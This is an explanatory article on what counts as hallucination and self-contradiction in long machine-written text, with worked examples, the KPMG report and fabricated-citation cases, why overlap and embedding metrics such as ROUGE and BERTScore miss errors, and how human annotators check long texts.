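# Detecting Factual Errors and Self-Contradictions in Long Machine-Written Text

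## What counts as a factual error or a self-contradiction

Large language models write by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. The result is usually fluent, but some of it is false. Researchers call it hallucination when a model states as fact something that is untrue, invented, or unsupported by the source text in its prompt. Long texts such as reports and encyclopedia articles are also prone to self-contradiction, where two or more statements in the same text cannot all be true. Both faults are hard to detect automatically, partly because the standard scores for machine-written text measure how closely its wording matches a reference text, and a wrong number changes the wording very little.

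Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" covers. Early users of the term meant text that was unfaithful to a source, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026). Definitions have since diverged, and the share of papers that define the term at all has fallen since 2021. Anyone who compares detectors across benchmarks is therefore partly comparing definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

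A small example helps to keep the terms apart. It is invented: neither the trial nor the paragraph exists. Suppose that, according to a source document, a clinical trial enrolled 412 patients and the treatment cut deaths by 12 percent. A model summarising the document writes:

> The trial enrolled 412 patients and cut deaths by 62 percent. It ran for two years at nine hospitals. None of the 380 patients enrolled withdrew.

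### The source, the world and the text itself

A statement is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true of the world. The 62 percent is unfaithful because the source has 12. It is probably also false, but that depends on the source being right. If 12 were a misprint for 62, the model's sentence would be true but still unfaithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the input lists 2001 as Google's founding year and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful.

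The two years and nine hospitals are a different matter, because the source is silent about both. They are unsupported, which is weaker than contradicted, and they may well be true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference into two formulas. Let R be the reference text and c any claim in the model's answer, and read "R ⊨ c" as "R supports c". Then an answer counts as a hallucination:

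- under the faithfulness criterion, if for at least one claim R ⊭ c;
- under the factual-correctness criterion, if for at least one claim R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific, checkable detail and is untrue.

The two criteria give different results when a text adds a true claim that is not in the reference. If the trial did run at nine hospitals, that claim is an error under the first criterion but not under the second. Valjakka and colleagues studied question answering, where the reference is often only a few words long, so a strict faithfulness rule counts correct answers as errors when they include extra information. They accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries. The second criterion also treats any conflict with the reference as an error, which is reasonable when the reference is a quiz answer but riskier when it is an arbitrary web page.

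Factual errors also divide into wrong details and fabrications. The 62 percent is a wrong detail: the trial has a real figure for deaths and the model got it wrong. A quotation from an investigator who never spoke would be a fabrication, and so would a follow-up study that nobody ran. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) offers a pair of examples from existing test sets. In one, a model puts the number of EU states using the euro at 19, where the answer key has 20. In the other, a model lists the "chromoflare device" among the great inventions of the twentieth century, and there is no such device. (The answer key for the euro has itself gone out of date, since Bulgaria joined in January 2026. Factuality sometimes needs a date attached.)

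Wrong details and fabrications call for different evidence. One good source is enough to refute a wrong detail. A checker who looks up a fabrication finds nothing, but that may only mean the search was poor. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) sort hallucinations into eleven types. One of these, fictional attribution, covers made-up information about real people or things, such as quotes that no reliable source can confirm or disprove. How to label such content is a matter of choice. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) count everything unverifiable as hallucination to keep the standard clear, and acknowledge that others would not.

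Finally, the paragraph gives the number of enrolled patients as 412 in its first sentence and 380 in its last. A reader can notice this error without the source or any knowledge of the trial. *TVIR* (2026), a work on AI agents that write long illustrated reports, defines a contradiction as two or more statements that cannot all be true at face value, with no explanation in the report that resolves the conflict. The two numbers could both be correct if the model had written that 32 patients dropped out before treatment and that 380 received the drug.

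Xu and colleagues file contradictions within a text under faithfulness, on the ground that finding them takes no outside facts. For detection it is more useful to keep them separate, because a faithfulness check needs the source and a contradiction check does not. Here is how the claims in the paragraph fare:

| Claim | Against the source | Against the world | Against the rest of the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
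| 412 patients enrolled | Supported | True, if the source is right | Conflicts with 380 |
| Deaths fell by 62 percent | Conflicts with 12 percent | False, if the source is right | No conflict |
| Two years, nine hospitals | No mention | Unknown without more evidence | No conflict |
| 380 patients enrolled | Conflicts with 412 | False, if the source is right | Conflicts with 412 |
| Nobody withdrew | No mention | Unknown without more evidence | No conflict |

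### What a contradiction proves

In strict logic, two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true. de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, found this too narrow for practical use and instead counted sentences that are extremely unlikely to be true together. By their definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. They also required that both sentences concern the same event. Enrolments of 412 in one trial and 380 in another do not contradict each other, so a detector has to work out what each number refers to before comparing them. Mismatched numbers were the most common type of contradiction, making up 29 percent of the 131 that de Marneffe and colleagues collected from news, Wikipedia and similar text.

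If statements contradict each other, at least one must be false, and a reader can know this without researching the subject. The contradiction alone doesn't show which statement is false, or whether more than one is. The logic textbook chapter *Consistency and Inconsistency* separates contradictories, of which exactly one is true ("the house is all green", "the house is not all green"), from contraries, which can both be false ("all green", "all blue"). The two enrolment figures are contraries, because both would be false if the true number were 395.

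Two sentences that contradict each other can both be false, and this happens in practice. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write a second version of sentences it had already produced, then looked for pairs that contradicted each other. Both sentences were false in 63.1 percent of those pairs. This figure shouldn't be applied to current reports, because the model is long obsolete and only one sentence of each pair came from the original text. It is still a good reason not to fix a contradiction by keeping whichever sentence looks better.

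Consistency does little to show that a text is correct. The textbook's example is "Abraham Lincoln is my mother" and "Abraham Lincoln is your mother", which are consistent but both false. In the trial paragraph, changing 412 to 380 would remove the contradiction but make the paragraph worse. The most serious error, the 62 percent, contradicts nothing else there, so comparing the paragraph's statements with each other could not reveal it.

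Statements can conflict as a group even when no two of them do. An example is a description of a trial in which 412 patients enrolled, 250 received the drug and a separate group of 190 received a placebo. Any two of these figures are compatible, but the two groups add up to 440 patients, which is more than the number enrolled.

### Units and measures

Many detection methods use entailment, also known as natural language inference. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first should accept the second. An entailment model classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The source entails "the trial enrolled more than 400 patients", contradicts "deaths fell by 62 percent" and is neutral on the claim about nine hospitals. The label depends only on the two texts, so a model comparing a claim with a source cannot tell a true addition from a false one, as Valjakka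 and colleagues note.

An atomic claim is a short statement of one piece of information that a checker can verify separately. The first sentence of the example contains two atomic claims, one that matches the source and one that doesn't, and a single verdict on the whole sentence would not distinguish between them.

To illustrate the measures of a detector, suppose a text has 100 atomic claims, 5 of them false, and the detector flags 10 claims, 4 of which are actually false.

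- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false: 4 of 10, or 40 percent.
- Recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags: 4 of 5, or 80 percent.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound claims that the detector passes. Here it passes 89 of 95, about 94 percent, so balanced accuracy is about 87 percent.
- AUROC applies to detectors that produce a suspicion score instead of a verdict. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1.

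Plain accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. A detector that never flags anything would classify 95 of the 100 claims correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy and AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is. The detector above has a balanced accuracy of 87 percent, yet more than half of its alarms are false.

### What length adds

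Suppose each claim a model makes has a 99 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with four claims then has a 96 percent chance of being free of error, while a report with 100 claims has only a 37 percent chance. The verdict "this text contains an error" becomes less informative as texts grow, because it is true of most long texts, and an editor needs to know where the error is.

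Errors are also harder to find in long text because they sit among many true statements. In a report with 500 claims and 5 errors, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct claims raises about 25 false alarms and catches at most 5 real errors. The errors also look like the text around them. Zhang and colleagues observe that models now produce false statements plausible enough that experts in medicine and law struggle to spot them.

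Contradictions are harder to spot when the conflicting statements are far apart. The two enrolment figures in the example are two sentences apart, but in a real report one might be in the summary and the other in an appendix. Someone who checked each page separately would find nothing wrong with either. Even a simple claim can depend on distant text. A reader can't check "It ran for two years" without knowing what "it" is. Zhang and colleagues associate self-contradiction with long answers, and suggest that models lose track of what they wrote earlier. In their example, an answer about the NBA commissioner starts with Adam Silver and ends up discussing Stern, a former commissioner.

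### Two cases from practice

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, published a report on how companies use "agentic" AI, software that carries out tasks with some independence. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the Financial Times that the report described their AI incorrectly.

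GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, revealed the errors in its investigation *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Only 5 of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to a real source. Another 28 had paraphrased or invented parts, and 12 were too vague to trace. For the 33 citations whose likely source they could identify, the investigators also compared the source with the claim it was meant to support. They judged that 12 sources supported the claim, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not.

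This one document illustrates most of the distinctions above. It gets details wrong about a real thing, Emirates' assistant Sara, which is a robot rather than a mobile chatbot and cannot change flight bookings. Its claim about AI agents at the telecoms company KPN is a failure of faithfulness, because the "agents" on the cited page were human staff. The UBS footnote cites a real article by its correct title, but GPTZero found no agentic AI described in it, and the bank called the claim "factually incorrect", as reported in Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*. A tool that only checked whether the reference existed would have missed this error.

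One of the investigators' suspicions is weaker. In the report, 55 percent of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, while in a KPMG survey published the same month, 71 percent call it a top priority. GPTZero acknowledges that there may be an explanation. Both figures can be true, because more people will name something as *a* top priority than as *the* top priority.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement in the report as unconfirmed. The evidence that the report contained errors is much stronger because it includes denials from the organisations themselves.

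The KPMG report is a single document, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers for one type of fabrication, references to works that do not exist. They searched for each title in scholarly databases, used a language model to remove references to non-academic material, and searched for the rest on Google Scholar. Some genuine references always fail these searches because of garbled formatting or obscure venues. The failure rate held roughly steady until late 2022 and then climbed, and the researchers attributed the excess over the earlier rate to language models. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21 percent of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to 1.91 percent on SSRN, a repository for social science and law.

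Zhao and colleagues projected the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025, without identifying each one. They consider this a lower bound because their matching allowed for spelling and formatting errors and checked only titles. It would not flag a real paper cited with the wrong authors or year, an error that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats as separate from inventing a paper.

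The fake references were spread across many papers, with only a few in each. On the preprint server arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. Editors and reviewers also missed most of the hallucinated references in a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3 percent of which remained in the published journal articles.

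Citations are among the easiest things to check, because a database search can show whether a cited work exists. Zhao and colleagues consider it much harder to detect real sources cited for claims they do not support, and false statements in ordinary prose, for which no comparable index exists.

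## Why word-overlap and embedding metrics miss these errors

There is no index of all true sentences, so researchers have mostly scored machine-written text (the candidate) by its similarity to a text that a person wrote for the same task (the reference). BLEU, developed for machine translation in 2002, and ROUGE, developed for summarisation in 2004, are overlap metrics, which count the word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore, introduced by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) in a paper of the same name, is an embedding metric, which compares vector representations of words, so a synonym can raise the score.

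BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore do not test whether a statement is true, and this weakness has been known for years. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports hallucinated content in 25 percent of summaries from the leading systems of the day, which developers evaluated with ROUGE and similar scores. Yet *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) still lists all three as common metrics for faithfulness errors.

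### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "cut deaths" is a 2-gram, or bigram. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

pₙ = Σ min(cand(g), ref(g)) ÷ Σ cand(g)

Both sums run over the distinct n-grams g in the candidate, and cand(g) and ref(g) are the number of times g occurs in the candidate and the reference. Taking the smaller count is called clipping. If the reference contains "the" once, clipping lowers the unigram precision of the candidate "the the the the" from 1 to 1/4.

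Precision alone would favour very short candidates, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

Here c and r are the lengths of the candidate and the reference in words. A ten-word candidate for an eleven-word reference loses about 10 percent of its score. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, because a single sentence with no matching 4-gram would score zero.

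ROUGE-N divides the same clipped count by the number of n-grams in the reference. That gives recall, the share of the reference that the candidate reproduces. Many researchers now report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R). For single words it simplifies to:

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2m ÷ (c + r)

where m is the number of matching words after clipping. ROUGE-L replaces m with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed.

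### A worked example

In this example, the reference is the 11-word sentence "The trial enrolled 412 patients and cut deaths by 12 percent". The table reports ROUGE as F1 and BLEU at the sentence level without smoothing.

| Candidate | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 patients and cut deaths by 62 percent | No | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
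| The trial enrolled 412 patients and did not cut deaths by 12 percent | No | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The trial enrolled 12 patients and cut deaths by 412 percent | No | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mortality fell by about an eighth among the 412 participants | Roughly | 0.29 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

Changing 12 to 62 leaves ten of the eleven words in place, so ROUGE-1 is about 0.91. It changes two of the ten bigrams, "by 12" and "12 percent", so ROUGE-2 is 0.80. The paraphrase is about right, since an eighth is 12.5 percent, but it shares only "by", "the" and "412" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is about 0.29.

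On all of these metrics, any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the three false sentences. The third sentence describes something impossible, since deaths cannot fall by 412 percent, yet it gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because all its words are in the reference. BLEU and ROUGE-2 are more sensitive to word order and give it a lower score, but still not lower than the paraphrase's.

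The size of the penalty also doesn't depend on how serious the change is. Replacing "patients" with "participants" in the reference sentence is harmless, but ROUGE-1 is again 10/11.

### Matching words by their vectors

BERTScore was a response to the paraphrase problem. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", even though only the latter has the same meaning as the reference.

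The method first runs each text through a language model such as BERT, which turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the words around it. It scales the vectors to length 1, so that the product of two vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. Then it pairs each token with its most similar token in the other text and averages:

Recall = (1/r) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

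Precision = (1/c) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the vector of the i-th token in the reference, yⱼ is the vector of the j-th token in the candidate, and r and c now count tokens. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall. The matching is "greedy" because each token is matched to the most similar token in the other text, even if other tokens are matched to the same one.

In the trial example, "mortality" can now match "deaths" and "participants" can match "patients", so the paraphrase's score rises a lot. But the false sentence's score rises too. Models of this kind learn their vectors largely by predicting hidden words from context, so words that fit the same contexts tend to get similar vectors. Both 12 and 62 fit "cut deaths by ... percent". Suppose their similarity is 0.9 and every other word matches itself perfectly. The false sentence then scores 10.9/11, or 0.99, up from 0.91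 with exact matching, so the penalty for the wrong number falls from about 0.09 to 0.01. The accurate paraphrase would rank above the false copy only if its tokens matched better than 0.99 on average.

Negation causes a similar problem. "Cut deaths" and "did not cut deaths" are about the same subject, and both words of the first phrase also appear in the second, with nearly identical vectors. Adding "not" shifts the vectors of nearby words, since they depend on context, but the score has no rule that "not" reverses the claim.

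BERTScore has an optional setting that gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is −log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so "412" counts for far more than "the". This has limited effect because the weight multiplies the similarity, which can still be high when a number is wrong. If the changed number carried half the weight of the whole sentence and had a similarity of 0.9, the score would still be 0.95, assuming the other words matched perfectly.

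Raw BERTScores also bunch together in only part of their possible range, as Zhang, Kishore and colleagues observed. They proposed rescaling the scores against the average for a million random sentence pairs. This makes the scores easier to read but, as they point out, does not change how the candidates rank.

### Where the error gets lost

The simplest cause is that these metrics average over all the words, so a single error lowers the score less as the text gets longer. If a 1,000-word report matches its reference in every word except one figure, its ROUGE-1 is 0.999, even though that figure might be the only thing in the report that anyone acts on.

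Open-ended text adds a different difficulty, since many good answers exist and they share few words. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed how badly this can go. They worked with ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and built a system that topped the public leaderboard. Then they scored some deliberately useless answers alongside it. The figures are ROUGE-L on the validation questions, multiplied by 100:

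| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Answer to a random other question | 16.2 |
| RAG, an earlier system that looks up documents | 16.1 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Repeating the question scored higher than a real system and came within about a point of a human answer. The leaderboard system scored higher than the human answer, but volunteers preferred the human answer in 68 percent of comparisons and the system's in 14 percent, and the rest were ties. For one question about shielding electronics from solar flares, an unrelated answer about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4, while the genuine human answer scored 18.6.

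Length explains part of this. The system's answers averaged 187 words, and cutting them short lowered their scores. The human ceiling is also somewhat too low, because Reddit users can read earlier answers and may avoid repeating them, which reduces the overlap between human answers. Even allowing for both points, the score doesn't measure correctness, and it is still calculated the same way, although the systems tested are long out of date.

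A third cause is that the reference may not mention an invented detail at all. Adding "at nine hospitals" to the trial sentence leaves ROUGE-1 recall at 1.0 and lowers F1 to 0.88, because the extra words reduce precision. Both scores would be the same whether the trial ran at nine hospitals, ran at four, or never took place.

References can contain details that the source doesn't support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, with the journalist's introductory sentence as the reference. Annotators found information missing from the article in 76.9 percent of these references. The journalists presumably knew this information to be true, but a system can increase its overlap with the reference by guessing at similar background, which a faithfulness check should penalise.

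These metrics miss self-contradictions for a more basic reason, which is that they never compare one candidate sentence with another. Suppose the reference gives the enrolment as 412 in two places. A candidate with 412 in its summary and 380 in its appendix loses one match, while a candidate with 380 in both places loses two. The self-contradictory text therefore scores higher. That ranking may be defensible, since the text has fewer wrong numbers, but the contradiction did not affect the score. Greedy matching penalizes the error even less. Both mentions of 412 in the reference can match the single correct one in the candidate, so recall barely falls, and the 380 lowers precision only slightly.

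A better reference would help with missing details and, up to a point, with open-ended answers. It would do nothing for the contradiction.

### How closely the scores follow human judgement

To test this directly, Maynez and colleagues took 500 of the BBC articles and collected five summaries of each, four from neural systems and one by the journalist. In each of the 2,500 summaries, three trained annotators marked any words that the article did not support. For the 1,869 summaries with unsupported words, annotators then used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the summary was true.

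One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for the London mayoral election. A system generated a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had already been elected mayor, which gets the first name, the party and the result wrong. The summary's ROUGE-1 score was 45.7 out of 100, well above the 38.4 that the best of the four systems averaged over all 500 articles. The one accurate summary of that article did score higher, at 66.7.

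The researchers computed Spearman correlations between each metric's scores and the annotators' judgments of the summaries. A correlation of 1 means that the two rank the summaries identically, and 0 means no relationship. Correlations with faithfulness were 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.162 for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.190 for BERTScore. Correlations with factuality were lower, between 0.095 and 0.125. Comparing vectors, as BERTScore does, brought no improvement over matching words.

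The averages for whole systems are more mixed:

| System | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 30.0 | 74.3 | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 75.2 | 21.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 75.7 | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 38.4 | 78.9 | 26.9% | 34.7% |

Both metrics correctly identify the best system but rank the other three in the opposite order to the annotators. The differences in score between those three were not statistically significant, so this looks more like no relationship than an inverse one. In a further experiment, Maynez and colleagues chose, for each article, whichever of the four summaries the article most strongly entailed. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9 to 31.5 percent but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9, so anyone tuning a system for ROUGE would have rejected the improvement.

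*Grounded Keys-to-Text Generation* (Brahman, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reports much better figures. On 297 machine-written paragraphs about people, places and other entities, the Pearson correlation (a measure of how close a relationship is to a straight line) with human ratings of factuality was 0.48 for BLEU and 0.57 for both ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The paper's own question-answering metric, designed to measure factuality, scored only slightly higher, at 0.60.

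The gap probably arises mainly because the two studies' raters compared the text with different things. Brahman and colleagues showed raters sentences from the paragraph and asked how well the reference text and a list of known facts supported each one, then did the same in the other direction. Ratings based on agreement with the reference are bound to favour scores that measure resemblance to it. Maynez and colleagues' annotators compared each summary with the source article instead. The 0.57 is therefore encouraging for someone whose reference contains all the facts that matter, but most people checking a long report have no such document.

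An obvious fix is to compare the candidate with its source instead of a reference. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of BERTScore that does this in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. They measured its agreement with human hallucination labels by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scored 0.50. The results depended heavily on the data. The metric scored 0.83 on one set of question-answering responses, but 0.43, worse than guessing, on a set of dialogues about Wikipedia topics. It scored 0.70 and 0.67 on two other dialogue sets, but those scores overstate its ability. At the best cut-off for turning scores into verdicts, it labelled every response in both sets a hallucination, and was usually right only because most of them were hallucinations.

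### ROUGE as an answer key

To test a hallucination detector, researchers need answers already labeled right or wrong. Labeling by hand is slow, so many researchers have instead labeled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is below 0.3. Any errors in these labels distort the detector's reported performance. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined how large this distortion had been.

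The preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* gives two examples of ROUGE-L mislabeling answers, one in each direction. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reference was just "1813". Only one of the answer's twelve words matched, so ROUGE-L was 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer was labeled a hallucination. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes" where the reference had "24 episodes". One of the two words matched, so ROUGE-L was 0.50 and the wrong answer was accepted as correct.

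When the reference is one word, ROUGE almost inevitably marks longer correct answers wrong. An answer of c words that includes the reference scores 2 ÷ (c + 1), which is below the 0.3 cutoff for any answer of six words or more, so the label largely measures length. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, ROUGE labeled only 7.8 percent of answers from the small model Mistral-7B correct. GPT-4o mini, acting as a model judge (a language model prompted to assess another text), labeled 39.0 percent correct. When Mistral's prompt included five examples of short answers, the gap narrowed to 20.9 against 35.8 percent. With the same examples, the figures for another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, were nearly equal, at 28.1 and 29.2 percent.

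Janiak and colleagues then scored existing detectors against both sets of labels. These are the AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, without example answers in the prompt:

| Detector | What it uses | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Number of tokens | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Eigenscore | Spread of internal vectors over repeated answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model's own words were to it | 0.852 | 0.584 |
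| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning over repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Under ROUGE labels, the best of these detectors counts words. Perplexity's AUROC falls from 0.852 to 0.584, and since guessing scores 0.5, perplexity loses about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9 percent drop because they divide by the lower score, but relative to the starting score it is 31 percent. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in the answers without adding any information, and after four repetitions the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

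For Llama, however, the perplexity detector's score barely changed on NQ-Open, from 0.709 to 0.700, and semantic entropy's score rose on a set of trivia questions, from 0.769 to 0.832. How far an old result is inflated depends on the model and on how wordy its answers were, so old results can't all be corrected by the same amount.

The judge's labels have errors as well. Three people checked 200 of the Mistral answers and found that 73.6 percent of those the judge had marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 40.1 percent of those ROUGE had marked. Each method caught 95.7 percent of the wrong answers. The researchers deliberately chose cases where the two methods disagreed, so the results show that the judge is more reliable when they conflict, but the 40.1 percent shouldn't be read as ROUGE's usual precision.

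Better labels alone may not be enough. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models and traced much of the field's reported success to the way widely used benchmarks were built. A plain text-similarity score with no access to the model's internals scored almost perfectly on those benchmarks. Under controlled conditions, most of the established methods performed near chance. If a similarity score does very well on a hallucination benchmark, that is therefore a reason to inspect the benchmark before trusting the result.

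### What these scores can still do

Word-overlap and embedding metrics remain useful for their original purpose, which is comparing systems over many texts when good references exist. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, who introduced BERTScore, tested it on a 2018 set of translations into English. Its correlation with human rankings of whole systems was at least 0.988 for six of the seven source languages. For Turkish it was 0.499, below BLEU's 0.657, though there were only five systems to compare. These rankings reflect overall translation quality, of which factual accuracy is one part.

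In an experiment that bears more directly on factual accuracy, Brahman and colleagues gave the same text generator source passages from four search methods. People rated the factual precision of the results at 43, 57.5, 58 and 62 percent. ROUGE-L and BERTScore ranked the methods in the same order, although BERTScore rose only from 86.2 to 87.0. A developer could have used either score to choose a search method, but not to decide whether a particular paragraph was safe to publish.

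For short answers, ROUGE separates correct from incorrect answers better than its results at a fixed cut-off suggest. Measured against the judge's labels in Janiak and colleagues' data, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.92, depending on the model and prompt. BERTScore's was lower in all four settings. People can reasonably use a low score to select answers for human review, as long as they don't assume that a high-scoring answer is correct.

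Automatic methods can still catch a false number or a contradiction. In the 62 percent example, the mismatched words are "12" and "62". A program that listed them would show an editor the error, which averaging hides. Other automatic methods compare claims with evidence, or sentences with each other, and the 2022 TRUE study tested several kinds of consistency metric. In Maynez and colleagues' data, an entailment model that checked each summary against its article, without the reference, correlated with faithfulness at 0.431, more than twice as strongly as ROUGE or BERTScore.

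## How people check long texts, and what they miss

The reliability of human labels like those of Maynez and colleagues depends on how well people check the text, and long texts often get very little checking. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on systems that write summaries of 150 words or more, and found that 73 percent included no human evaluation of the long summaries.

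Human checkers can rate the whole text, mark errors as they read, or judge one small piece at a time.

### Rating the whole text

In 37 of the 44 papers that included human evaluation of long summaries, annotators judged each summary as a whole. Typically, an annotator reads the source and the summary, then picks a number on a scale.

Krishna and colleagues compared two sets of judgments of the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one set, three annotators rated each summary as a whole. In the other, three annotators accepted or rejected each clause, and the score was the share of clauses accepted. The table gives the standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

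| Summaries | Whole-text rating | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement is arithmetic, since an average of many small judgments varies less than a single overall rating. The whole-text ratings of the stories also came from an earlier study with different annotators. Moreover, annotators can agree on a score without agreeing on the errors. Two annotators who each reject 2 of 20 clauses will both give a score of 90, even if they rejected different clauses.

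Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so whole-text ratings may be good enough for comparing systems, but they don't show an editor which sentence is wrong.

### Marking errors in the text

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) developed Scarecrow, a scheme in which crowd workers highlight problems in a paragraph of news. Language models wrote most of the paragraphs and journalists wrote the rest, and the workers did not know who had written which. For each problem, a worker selects the smallest stretch of text that contains it, picks one of ten labels, rates the severity from 1 to 3 and explains what is wrong.

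One label is for self-contradiction, and a worker who uses it also marks the earlier statement. In an example from the training material, a shopping mall plans to furlough hundreds of employees but has no plans to restrict anyone's hours. Other labels cover bad arithmetic, breaches of common sense and "encyclopedic" errors, which are claims the worker knows to be false. "Needs Google" is for statements that a reader would have to look up.

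Workers were not allowed to look those statements up, so an invented statistic will usually get the "needs Google" label, as many true statements do. The paragraphs by journalists had the most text under this label.

Individual workers also missed a lot, which is why Dou and colleagues assigned ten to each paragraph. A single worker's marks for self-contradiction had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of only 0.09 when measured against the combined marks of the other nine. For encyclopedic errors, precision was 0.22 and recall was 0.03. These figures exaggerate the problem, because they count individual tokens and because the combined marks of nine people include false alarms. They are still a strong argument against relying on one reader.

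Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, designed a stricter procedure for reports generated from data, such as basketball stories based on match statistics. Their annotators look facts up, correct each error and sort it into one of six categories: number, name, word, context, not checkable and other. They check statements against the real world rather than the system's data, so correctly naming a team's next opponent is not an error, even if the data did not include the fixture. A context error is a phrase that misleads readers because of the text around it. For example, if a story credits one team's leading scorer with 18 points and continues "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", readers will assume that Thomas played for the same team, so the phrase is a context error if he played for the other.

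Annotators can often correct a sentence in several ways, and they choose the one with the fewest changes. Suppose Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, while Solomon Hill had 30 and 6. The sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds" then counts as one wrong name instead of two wrong numbers.

Good annotators were hard to find. Of 18 people who tried the qualifying task, 10 made no effort and 4 failed to find 70 percent of the known errors. Another passed but took no further work. The remaining three, all regular basketball players or viewers, found 418 errors in 21 stories, about 20 in each story of roughly 290 words. The systems that wrote the stories are obsolete, but the results are still informative about the annotators.

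The three agreed well on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.79. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 when checkers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by guessing. Thomson and Reiter calculated it after correcting marks that broke their rules.

At least two of the three annotators agreed on the type of 397 of the errors. In 103 of those cases, the third annotator had marked nothing, usually because they had overlooked a real error. Taking the majority view of three annotators compensates when one person misses an error, but it also discards any error that only one person notices.

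### Judging one piece at a time

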